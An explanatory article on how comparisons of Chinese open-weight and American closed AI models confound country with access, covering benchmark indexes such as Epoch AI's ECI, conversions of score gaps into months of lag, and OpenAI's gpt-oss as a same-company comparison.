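# Open-weight and closed models in comparisons of US and Chinese AI

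## What a comparison of Chinese open models with American closed ones measures

Some AI developers publish a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine its answers, so that anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. Others keep the weights private and sell access to the model online. By 2026 the strongest downloadable models came mostly from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, and the strongest paid models came from American ones, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI. Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI therefore often compare a downloadable Chinese model with a paid American one.

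An estimate from September 2026 shows how easily the contrast between open and closed models is confused with the one between Chinese and American models. The second edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The estimate uses measurements by METR, a research nonprofit that rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. By Mozilla's fit, closed models handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models do. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so they gain a factor of 1.74 in 4.4 months (2 to the power 4.4/5.5). Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models, which is a reason for some caution. But *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), written for the research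 institute Epoch AI, gives nearly the same figure using a different measure.

That calculation does not refer to countries. Baba Aissa (2026), in *La course aux modèles les plus puissants s'intensifie*, accordingly reported the gap as one between open models and the giants of AI. The technology news site Tom's Hardware turned it into a gap between nations. The headline of its *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* goes on to compare those models with "frontier US offerings", although the article correctly describes an open–closed gap. The confusion is understandable because the strongest open models in Mozilla's report are overwhelmingly Chinese, as Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) pointed out. Readers also make this mistake without a headline to prompt them. When the online tracker *How far do open weights trail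 the frontier* appeared, with curves for open and closed models but none for countries, a commenter welcomed it as a way to "track Chinese progress as opposed to American one".

### Two countries and two kinds of access

Outsiders can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, but they usually don't get its training data. Open source is a stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires an account of the training data, which Mozilla found in none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Only the developer, and sometimes selected partners, can use an unreleased model.

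The line between open and closed models is a little blurred. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis grades access on a scale, which in its *All indexes* starts at closed weights with no API for customers. One Mozilla chart has a separate category for models whose developers had promised the weights but not yet released them. For most purposes, a simple division into open and closed works if each model's status is given as of a stated date.

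The frontier of a group is the best score that any model in it has reached by a given date. Two countries and two kinds of access make four groups, and so four frontiers:

| Best score by | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| United States | UC | UO |
| China | CC | CO |

Unreleased models have no place in any of the four cells.

The usual comparison is UC − CO, the best American closed model against the best Chinese open-weight one. It runs diagonally across the table, so country and access change together. Either is a confound for the other, meaning a second difference between the things compared that could account for some or all of the result. To separate them one has to pass through one of the two remaining cells, and there is a choice of which:

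UC − CO = (UC − CC) + (CC − CO)

UC − CO = (UC − UO) + (UO − CO)

The upper line uses China's closed models as the middle term, adding the country gap among closed models to the access gap within China. The lower line uses America's open models instead, adding the country gap among open models to the access gap within the United States. Both lines hold for any scores because the middle term cancels.

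Suppose, using invented numbers, that UC = 100, UO = 96, CC = 94 and CO = 90, so the usual gap (UC − CO) is 10 points. If the comparison goes through China's closed models, country accounts for 6 points (100 − 94) and access for 4 (94 − 90). If it goes through America's open models, access accounts for 4 points (100 − 96) and country for 6 (96 − 90). Both routes give the same split, so one can say without qualification that country accounts for 6 of the 10 points.

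If CC falls to 92 and UO to 84, while UC stays at 100 and CO at 90, the usual gap between UC and CO is still 10 points. If we split that gap using China's closed models, country accounts for 8 points, most of the gap, and access for 2. If we split it using America's open models, access accounts for 16 points and country for minus 6, because China's open models now score higher than America's.

Both routes are arithmetically correct, but they agree only when UC − CC = UO − CO, that is, when the country gap is the same among closed models as among open ones. The gaps differ in the altered example because American companies sell their best model and give away a much weaker one, while Chinese companies give away nearly the best they have. Averaging the two routes assigns 1 point to country and 9 to access, which adds up to the full 10. But the average hides the most important result, which is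 that the American model is ahead among closed models and the Chinese model is ahead among open ones.

Publishing a model's weights does not make the model worse, although a closed service's benchmark score can reflect more than one set of weights. Mozilla notes that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in its charts, were scored as deployed systems with fallbacks. An access gap such as UC − UO mostly reflects which models companies choose to publish, and that choice may itself depend on the country they work in. In *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, a commentary in Fortune, Shao and Graylin (2026) argue that American export controls on chips pushed Chinese companies towards open release, since a company short of hardware can let foreign cloud providers run its models. If they are right, some of the difference attributed to access is due to country,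 and the scores alone cannot show how much.

According to the same commentary, the real race is now between open and closed models rather than between the United States and China. The gap between Chinese open models and American closed ones supports that reading no more than the opposite one. Choosing between the two readings also requires data on Chinese closed models (CC) and American open models (UO), which the usual comparison leaves out.

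### When the usual comparison is sound

The usual comparison is often a good measurement, though. A country's best released model is the better of its best closed model and its best open one. For the United States, that is the closed one. If China's best released model is open-weight, then UC − CO is the difference between the two countries' best released models, even though one is a download and the other a subscription. If China's best is closed, the usual comparison overstates that difference by CC − CO (2 points in the altered example). It can't understate the difference between released models.

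Which of these holds depends on the date. In Epoch AI's dated scores, Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max led all Chinese models from 19 May 2026 until July, when Moonshot announced its open-weight Kimi K3. By 1 September, when Mozilla's data end, Kimi K3 was both the best Chinese model and the best open one, so the open–closed gap and the US–China gap were the same. The Tom's Hardware headline was therefore nearly right for that date, but not exactly, because Mozilla drew its 4.4-month figure from a trend through open models over time, and a trend through Chinese models could differ.

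So where does the confound do its damage? Mainly in what people go on to infer.

Attributing the 4.4-month gap to China's shortage of chips assumes that the whole gap is due to country, while attributing it to the release of weights assumes that it is all due to access. The number is compatible with both explanations, and also with the altered example above, where country helps the American side in one column of the table and hurts it in the other.

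Edwards and Emberson warn that their estimate probably understates the real gap between open and closed models, because closed developers do not always release their most capable models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, adds a similar caution to a count of lags in days, since laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap between released models equals the gap between the models developers actually have only if both sides hold their models back for equally long. Anthropic, for one, gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners without releasing it publicly.

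This also affects statements about open models in general. In the autumn of 2026, "open models are four months behind" was largely a statement about a few Chinese companies. Had they stopped publishing weights, UO would in time have become the best open model, and in the altered example the open–closed gap would have grown from 10 points to 16 although no model had got worse. The best open model is also a poor guide to the ones people can run themselves. Mozilla's own hardware chart, which Tom's Hardware highlighted, puts the best open model that fits on one server about 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor about 23 points below.

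### How a model gets a single score

All this assumes that each cell holds one number, but a model has no single number until somebody combines the results of many tests, or benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of questions and tasks with a scoring rule. Each is informative only for a while, because weak and very weak models both score near zero, and strong and very strong ones both score near 100%. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that models pass through the useful range in between so quickly that no one test can show a long trend.

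The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, deals with this by a method from educational testing called item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. It treats each model as having an ability and each benchmark as having a difficulty, both on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the rule that connects them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α, the slope, describes how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. The expected score is 50% when C equals D, higher when C is greater than D, and lower when C is less. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should get 59% and 72%.

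Epoch AI estimates models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulties from existing scores, because neither is known beforehand. It finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce those scores, and gives a range of uncertainty for each. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, but it does need at least four in the informative range, between 10% and 90%. A good score on a hard benchmark raises the estimate of a model's ability, and a benchmark counts as hard if able models do badly on it. Because these estimates depend on each other, Epoch AI fits them all at once.

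The resulting scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, and says that only differences between models' scores are meaningful. A gap of 10 points should represent the same step in ability anywhere on the scale. This matters because the algebra above subtracts scores and adds the differences.

The better-known Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is simpler. It is a weighted average of tests that the company selects. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a version with nine tests in four categories, each category worth 25%. Raschka reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general, for an overall score of 26.0. If the company had weighted knowledge work at 40% and the other three categories at 20% each, the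 same answers would have scored about 29.

Those weights change from version to version. In version 4.3, of September 2026, Artificial Analysis still divided the index 30/20/30/20 among a somewhat different set of categories. The tests change too, because the company adds harder ones as models master the old. As a result, the top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, which puzzled the Substack writer datamager because the models had plainly improved. The gap between two models therefore can't be calculated from scores in different versions of the index.

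Artificial Analysis has a second index, the Progress Index v1, which is easy to confuse with the Intelligence Index. The Progress Index appears in the company's *AI Trends* and is an item response theory estimate built on its own evaluations, so it is much closer in kind to the ECI than to a weighted average. Raschka uses it for this reason, to put models from 2024 and 2026 on one scale.

Neither method is biased by construction towards a country or a kind of access. Epoch AI uses only benchmark scores in its fit, not developer, date or computing power. Its data table lists country and accessibility in separate columns, and Artificial Analysis publishes separate charts by country, by country among open-weight models only, and by open against closed. Country and access become confounded later, when someone subtracts the scores of two models that differ in both.

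The choice of tests can still favour one side. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public tests. It put the same sort of models 8 to 10 months behind on held-out tests, whose questions developers have never seen and so cannot train on.

### From scores to months

Few people have a sense of how big an 8-point gap on an index is, so analysts convert the gap into time. They most commonly do this by finding when a closed model first reached the open model's score. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) defines the lag for an open model released on date D with score S as D − T, where T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or more. On a plot of each group's best score to date, the lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines at the trailing model's score. Two trailing models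 with the same lag can therefore be very different numbers of points behind the current leader.

The measured lag depends on the date chosen for D. Raschka found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grew only because 29 days had passed, since the model and the date on which a closed model first matched it stayed the same. Measured this way, a group's lag grows by a day every day and drops when the group releases a better model, so it will nearly always be smaller on a release day than on other days.

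Models also arrive in jumps and rarely have equal scores, which makes the lag harder to measure. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) describes three ways to handle this. Matching the trailing model with the next leading model above it understates the lag, and matching it with the next one below overstates it. The third way is to fit a smooth line through each group's record and measure the gap between the lines. First-crossing dates always use the model above, so they tend to understate the lag. To get such a line for the frontier as a whole, Epoch AI fits a straight line through only the models that held the top score on the day of their release. That line has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 7 points along it equals half a year.

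scaling01 prefers fitted lines because they follow the underlying trend and show whether a gap is growing or shrinking, and concedes that they depend on the type of curve and smooth over real breaks. For Kimi K3 in July 2026 the results were as follows.

| Lag of Kimi K3 behind the US frontier | Between neighbouring models | Between fitted lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
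| ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

One analyst's estimates of the lag for a single Chinese model, Kimi K3, on a single date range from five weeks to six months. Part of the spread arises because Kimi K3 scored above the earlier Chinese trend, so a line fitted to its predecessors understates its performance. The larger part comes from the choice of index. A headline figure in months is hard to interpret without the name of the index and the method.

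Every lag so far has been backward-looking, meaning the time since the leading group first reached the trailing group's current score. A forward-looking lag is the time the trailing group will need to reach the leading group's current score. The two are equal only if both groups advance at the same speed, and in Mozilla's figures the speeds differ. Closed models lead by a factor of 1.74 in task length, which is 0.8 of a doubling. They covered that stretch at 5.5 months per doubling, so the backward-looking lag is 4.4 months. Open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months, so if they keep that pace, the forward-looking lag is 0.8 × 3.9, or about 3.1 months.

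On the ECI, the difference goes the other way. Based on the fitted lines, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Claude Mythos Preview's estimated score around 7 March 2027. That is 11 months after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but less than eight months after the announcement of Kimi K3, so here too the number depends heavily on the starting date. The uncertainty band around the 11 months ran from under 9 to over 14. Unlike a backward-looking lag, which can be checked against public release dates, this figure is a forecast, and it assumed that Chinese laboratories would continue at their average pace of the preceding years.

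## Epoch AI's separate estimates of the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag

Epoch AI has used the ECI to estimate the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag separately. It estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In October 2025 it estimated that open models were three months behind closed ones, and in May 2026 it put the gap at four months.

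| Trailing and leading group | Period | Average lag | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | none published |
| Open behind closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | 7 points |
| Open behind closed models | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points |

Epoch AI's estimates of the Chinese lag (seven months) and the open-weight lag (three or four months) largely concern the same models. Epoch AI points out that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, and finds it unsurprising that the two gaps are similar. The Chinese lag is still about twice as long, but most of that difference comes from how Epoch AI calculated the averages. The difference is therefore weak evidence that being Chinese affects a model's lag more than being open-weight does.

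### American models in the open group

In the scores behind Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, American, British, French and Chinese developers traded the lead among open models during 2023 and 2024. The last American model to lead was Microsoft's Phi-4, for two weeks in December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 took the lead on 26 December, and every later leader up to May 2026 was Chinese.

The release of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024 brought open models level with closed ones on this measure, while Chinese models still lagged. Llama 3.1-405B was only about 1 point behind the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI rated the two as level until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. The best Chinese model in July, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, was more than 4 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

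However, this explains less of the difference than one might expect. Llama 3.1-405B stayed ahead of the Chinese models for only eight weeks, until Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B passed it by a third of a point, and eight weeks can't change an average over almost three years by much. Earlier leads by American open models hardly affected the lag, because no open model from any country matched GPT-4, released in March 2023, until DeepSeek-V2 did in May 2024. Before then, the best open model and the best Chinese model both trailed GPT-4, so they had the same lag on a day-by-day count.

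### Averages over days and averages over scores

To estimate the Chinese lag, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on each day and finds the last date when the best American score was no more than 1 point higher. The time since then is that day's lag, and the published figure is the average over all days. It leaves out the first record-holder from each country, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B, because neither was likely to have been at the true frontier. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first reached GPT-4's level.

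Epoch AI calculated the October 2025 open-weight estimate differently. It plotted the best closed score and the best open score over time, and measured the gap in time between the two lines at each score both had reached. The estimate is the average of these gaps, with every point on the scale weighted equally, however long the open models took to gain it.

An average over scores leaves out gaps that open models have not yet closed. The best open model with a score in October 2025 was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, at 139.6. A closed model, OpenAI's o1, had first passed that score in December 2024, so the lag at that score was a little over five months. By the end of October, R1 still led the scored open models, and o1 had been out for more than ten months. The average omits those extra months, which a daily count would include. It also omits the range between 139.6 and GPT-5's 150,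 because no open model with a score had passed 139.6.

Epoch AI warned in October that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, because newer open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2 did not yet have enough test results for a score. It would therefore be wrong to treat the October figure as simply too low.

In May 2026 Epoch AI went back to averaging over days and estimated a four-month gap. This does not show that open models fell further behind, although Epoch AI describes the gap as slightly larger than the October one. The October figure was, more precisely, 3.5 months, and 4 months is well inside its 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap in points rose from 7 in October to 8 in May, a change far smaller than the width of the October interval, which ran from 0 to 14.

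### When a lower score counts as caught up

All three estimates count a trailing model as level with a slightly better one, which is sensible because ECI scores are themselves estimates. The country estimate allows a fixed gap of 1 point. Both open-weight estimates instead use a statistical test, which allows a considerably larger gap.

In the May 2026 version, Epoch AI draws a random set from its benchmark results, with repeats allowed, and refits the whole index to that set. It does this many times, a procedure known as bootstrapping, and gets a slightly different score for each model each time. Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refits, even if it scores lower in all the others.

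The test is a fair way to check whether the data rule out a tie, but as a measure of lag it resolves all uncertainty in the trailing model's favor. If the benchmark results were noisier, more models would count as tied and the lag would get shorter, even if no model had improved. Epoch AI also calculates the lag by requiring the open model to score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up with, which raises the average for January to May 2026 from four months to six.

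Six months is already close to the country estimate of seven. The two estimates still cover different periods, but the May scores allow a comparison over the same one. Four models, all Chinese, held the lead among open models between 1 January and 28 May 2026: DeepSeek-V3.2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Among models with a score, the best Chinese model was closed for only one week, from the release of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus on 31 March to that of GLM-5.1 on 7 April.

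Over those 148 days, the best open model was on average 8.1 points behind the best American model, and the best Chinese model was 8.0 points behind. (The open figure is 8.2 without GLM-5.1, whose access field is blank in Epoch AI's table.) The Chinese and open gaps are therefore nearly equal when the period and method are the same, so the contrast between seven months and four can't be used to judge whether country or access matters more.

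### The four frontiers in May 2026

Epoch AI's May table also includes scores for the two frontiers that the usual comparison leaves out. The highest scores in each group as of 28 May 2026 were as follows, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| United States | GPT-5.5 Pro: 159.35 (155.79 to 167.47) | gpt-oss-120b: 140.79 (135.32 to 148.00) |
| China | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview: 150.16 (147.01 to 159.05) | Kimi K2.6: 151.60 (148.44 to 159.28) |

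The usual comparison, GPT-5.5 Pro against Kimi K2.6, puts the American model 7.8 points ahead. The American lead is larger among closed models, at 9.2 points, but China leads by 10.8 points among open models. The best American closed model is 18.6 points above the best American open one, while in China the best open model is 1.4 points above the best closed one.

This is the same pattern as in the previous section's altered example, but stronger. If we split the usual gap using China's closed models, country accounts for 9.2 points and access for minus 1.4. If we use America's open models instead, access accounts for 18.6 points and country for minus 10.8. The two estimates for country differ by 20 points, though the whole gap is less than 8. Averaging the two splits would give minus 0.8 points for country and 8.6 for access, which would again hide the reversal.

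Some of the four entries are less certain than others. Epoch AI's table does not list how Qwen 3.6 Max Preview is available. If we count only models explicitly listed as closed, Qwen 3.6 Plus becomes the Chinese closed entry with a score of 149.08, and the American lead among closed models grows to 10.3 points. The American open entry, gpt-oss-120b, was almost ten months old by then, and Google's newer Gemma 4 31B had no score. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released nine days before the end of the period, also had no score.

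#### Which of the differences are certain

The confidence intervals of GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 overlap by more than 3 points, so it may seem that measurement error could explain the American lead in the usual comparison.

That reading is too pessimistic. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are the fixed points of the scale, yet even they have intervals of 146.4 to 157.6 and 127.6 to 135.6 in this table. Much of the width therefore seems to come from shifts that move many models up or down together, which largely cancel when we subtract one model's score from another's. The interval for the average gap between open and closed models supports this, since it is only 4 points wide (7 to 11 points), while the intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 are each about 11 points wide.

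The American lead in the usual comparison is thus secure. The American lead among closed models very probably is too, since it is larger and the models have similar intervals, though Epoch AI publishes no interval for that difference. China's lead among open models is secure even by the crude test, because the intervals of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6 do not overlap. The intervals of America's closed and open models do not overlap either.

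China's best open model and its best closed one scored 1.4 points apart, but their intervals nearly coincide, so we can't tell from the scores which was better. The American lead over China among closed models (9.2 points) differs from the lead in the usual comparison (7.8) by the same 1.4 points, so we also can't say which lead was larger.

#### The same four frontiers with later scores

Scores on the ECI change after publication because Epoch AI refits the index as new test results come in. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.6 in the October 2025 table, 141.8 in the December table and 142.2 in the May 2026 table, although the model had not changed. Comparisons between models should therefore use scores from the same table.

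Such revisions can change a lag by months. In Epoch AI's December table, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and the best was more than 1 point below it, so the Chinese lag in mid-December was about eight months. By May, DeepSeek-V3.2's score had risen from 144.6 to 146.5, less than 1 point below o3. Under the country estimate's rule, the model would now count as having matched o3 as of its own release, and the lag for the same day in December would be about six months.

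As a check, the right-hand column below shows the four frontiers using only Epoch AI's scores from 1 September 2026, still limited to models released by 28 May. Two of the four entries change. Gemma 4 31B (142.40) replaces gpt-oss-120b, and Qwen3.7-Max (153.55) replaces Qwen 3.6 Max Preview.

| Difference in ECI points on 28 May 2026 | Scores of May | Scores of September |
|---|---|---|
| US closed minus Chinese open (usual comparison) | 7.8 | 10.7 |
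| US closed minus Chinese closed | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| US open minus Chinese open | −10.8 | −8.6 |
| US closed minus US open | 18.6 | 19.3 |
| Chinese closed minus Chinese open | −1.4 | 2.6 |

The large differences remain, with America still ahead among closed models, China still ahead among open ones, and a gap of close to 19 points between America's closed and open models. The small difference between China's closed and open models changes sign, which is unsurprising given the earlier intervals. The change comes from Qwen3.7-Max, as the older Qwen model is still below Kimi K2.6 in the September scores. The intervals of Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi K2.6 still overlap slightly.

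China's best released model was thus open-weight on the May scores but closed on the September ones, so the usual comparison now overstates the gap between the countries' best released models by 2.6 points.

The first row is more worrying. Both columns compare the same two models on the same date, but the gap still grew by 3 points, mainly because GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose. That 3-point change is larger than the difference between open and closed models in China on either set of scores.

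### The May gap in months

In the May scores, the frontier rose 22.7 points in the 19 months between o1-mini and GPT-5.5 Pro. That is about 14 points a year, the same pace as in Epoch AI's September trend. At that pace, the 7.8-point gap in the usual comparison equals 6.6 months.

The lag is 6.3 months if it is counted instead from the first model to score above Kimi K2.6's 151.6, which was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5 on 18 November 2025. The two methods give results within two weeks of each other.

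They differ as soon as we allow for ties. Gemini 3 Pro is less than 2 points above Kimi K2.6. If we treat them as tied, the lag starts on 11 December, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro overtook Gemini 3 Pro, and falls to 5.5 months. GPT-5.2 Pro is only 2.6 points above Kimi K2.6. If we treat those two as tied too, the lag starts on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3 Codex and falls to 3.7 months. The same 7.8-point gap can therefore correspond to a lag of anywhere from under four months to more than six and a half, depending on which scores we treat as tied.

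The statistical allowance also explains most of the mismatch in Epoch AI's own figures. An average gap of 8 points corresponds to 6.9 months along the trend, but the published lag is four months. Without the allowance, the lag would be six months, so the allowance accounts for two months of the roughly three-month difference. The rest is probably due to the frontier's uneven progress, which the straight trend line smooths over.

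That unevenness matters most where the frontier barely rose. In the May scores, the frontier went from 150.00 to only 150.21 between August and November 2025, then jumped by more than 3 points with Gemini 3 Pro. China's best closed model, Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, scores 150.16, which falls within that flat stretch. The first American model to score higher was GPT-5 Pro, by 0.05 points, which makes the lag 7.7 months. If the Qwen model had scored 0.2 points lower, the first American model above it would have been GPT-5, and the lag would be 9.7 months. If it had scored 0.2 points higher, the first would have been Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag would be 6.3 months.

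The trend converts the 9.2-point gap between the best closed models to 7.9 months. A change of 0.2 points moves that estimate by only about five days, so for a single pair of models the trend is the more stable of the two conversions. But nobody can check the result against actual dates, because it is based on a smooth frontier that never existed.

### Lags in particular skills

A lag on a general index also may not hold for a particular ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its studies on the subject, includes a September 2026 test in which models reason about 60 photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. Scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models trailed closed ones by about seven months. The lag in hacking was six to seven months in October.

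Both figures are higher than the general estimate of four months, but they come from later dates and may have been calculated with different matching rules. The general estimate may also be too low. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public tests, and the ECI takes many of its scores from those tests.

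## gpt-oss: an American open model released in the same week as GPT-5

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Two days later it released its flagship, GPT-5, as a closed model. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, GPT-5 has an ECI of 150.0 and gpt-oss-120b has 140.8. The 9.2-point gap between these two models, released by one American company in the same week, is larger than the 7.8-point gap between the best American closed model and the best Chinese open model in the same table.

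The releases of gpt-oss and GPT-5 come close to a natural experiment, in which most conditions are equal without a researcher arranging it. Both models came from the same American developer in the same week, so a gap between America and China can't explain any of the 9.2-point difference between them.

### What OpenAI released

Before gpt-oss, OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. It released the new models under Apache 2.0, a standard license that lets anyone use, change and sell the software (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). The figures below come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a technical description published the same day.

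| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 32 |
| Experts used per token | 4 | 4 |
| Size of the weights | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB |

Both gpt-oss models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks four of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The computer has to hold all the parameters in memory, but for each token the larger model uses only about 4% of them. OpenAI also stored the experts' weights at 4.25 bits per parameter, so that the larger model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The smaller one needs only 16 GB.

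OpenAI trained both models on text alone, mostly in English, with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. Training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, and the smaller one took a little over a tenth of that. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to teach them to reason step by step, much as it had for its closed models o3 and o4-mini. Users can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b scores 67.1% at low effort, 73.1% at medium and 80.1% at high.

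OpenAI described the gpt-oss models as a complement to its paid services. It recommended them to developers who want to adapt a model and run it on their own hardware, and said they would help smaller organizations and emerging markets that could not afford closed models. It told developers that the paid models remained the best option for images, built-in tools and easy integration. OpenAI also gave a national reason for the release, saying that access to open models "created in the US helps expand democratic AI rails". Other companies could now host the models, and Amazon offered OpenAI models to its cloud customers for the first time.

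OpenAI said gpt-oss-120b performed nearly as well as o4-mini, a small closed model it had released that April. OpenAI's own scores largely support this. At high effort, gpt-oss-120b got 80.1% on GPQA Diamond against o4-mini's 81.4%, and 62.4% against 68.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. It did better than o4-mini on a test of health conversations. It compares less well on the ECI, where it is 6.1 points behind o4-mini and 0.8 points behind even the older o3-mini, which OpenAI said it outperforms. Artificial Analysis, in a passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), ranked it above o3-mini but below o4-mini.

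### Two OpenAI models, two days apart

At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, the 9.2-point gap equals 7.9 months. Release dates give nearly the same answer. The first model to score above 140.8 was OpenAI's o1, which became available to developers on 17 December 2024, 7.6 months before gpt-oss. When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling in METR's measure of task length. By that rule, GPT-5 should handle tasks about 3.6 times as long as gpt-oss can.

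Anyone who judged OpenAI's ability by gpt-oss-120b would have put the company almost eight months behind the frontier in the same week that it advanced the frontier with GPT-5.

The confidence intervals for GPT-5 and gpt-oss overlap by less than 2 points, and some of the uncertainty affects both scores in the same direction, so there is little doubt that GPT-5 ranks higher. GPT-5 also beat gpt-oss on all eight benchmarks with published scores in the US government's tests, described below.

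#### How much of the gap is size

An obvious possible explanation for the difference between the two models is the scale of their training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 66 trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train GPT-5 and 4.9 trillion trillion to train gpt-oss-120b, a ratio of about 13. Epoch AI is confident in the gpt-oss-120b estimate, which is based on OpenAI's figure of 2.1 million processor-hours, but labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative.

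Training compute is also a poor measure of ability unless the models were trained with similar methods. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4.5, a closed model from February 2025, used 78 times as much compute as gpt-oss-120b, yet it scores 3 points lower. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) offers a possible explanation. Around September 2024, developers found ways to train models to reason that could replace roughly nine-tenths of the initial training on text without loss of performance. GPT-5 and gpt-oss benefited from these methods, but GPT-4.5 did not, so the 13-fold difference in compute between GPT-5 and gpt-oss is probably more meaningful than the 78-fold difference between GPT-4.5 and gpt-oss-120b.

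Training compute still isn't an exact measure of effort. Epoch AI also points out that a large model can generate training data for a small one, and it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. OpenAI says its most advanced internal models informed the techniques it used for gpt-oss. If those models also supplied training data, gpt-oss depended on them more than its own compute figure suggests.

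GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, two smaller closed models that OpenAI released on the same day as GPT-5, provide better evidence. They score 145.6 and 141.0, so OpenAI's closed releases of 7 August span 9 points, and the smallest is level with gpt-oss-120b. One would expect a gap of this size between a large and a small OpenAI model of that summer, whether or not the small model's weights were public. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute went into GPT-5 nano, so its match in size with gpt-oss-120b is a guess, but the comparison suggests that open release itself explains little of the gap between gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.

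### Qwen3 and gpt-oss at equal training compute

The opposite comparison is between open-weight models from different countries. Alibaba published a new version of its open-weight Qwen3-235B eleven days before gpt-oss, and Epoch AI estimates that the two models used almost the same amount of training compute. The table also includes the April version of Qwen3-235B.

| | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | Qwen3-235B, April 2025 |
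|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (trillion trillion operations) | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Total parameters | 117 billion | 235 billion | 235 billion |
| Active parameters | 5.1 billion | 22 billion | 22 billion |
| ECI | 140.8 | 145.8 | 139.7 |
| Confidence interval | 135.3 to 148.0 | 142.3 to 153.0 | 136.0 to 145.2 |

The July version of Qwen3-235B is 5.0 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b. In the usual comparison for that August, GPT-5 led Qwen3-235B by only 4.2 points. If we use gpt-oss-120b to split that lead, access accounts for 9.2 points, which is GPT-5's lead over the American open model, and country accounts for minus 5.0, because the Chinese open model scored higher than the American one.

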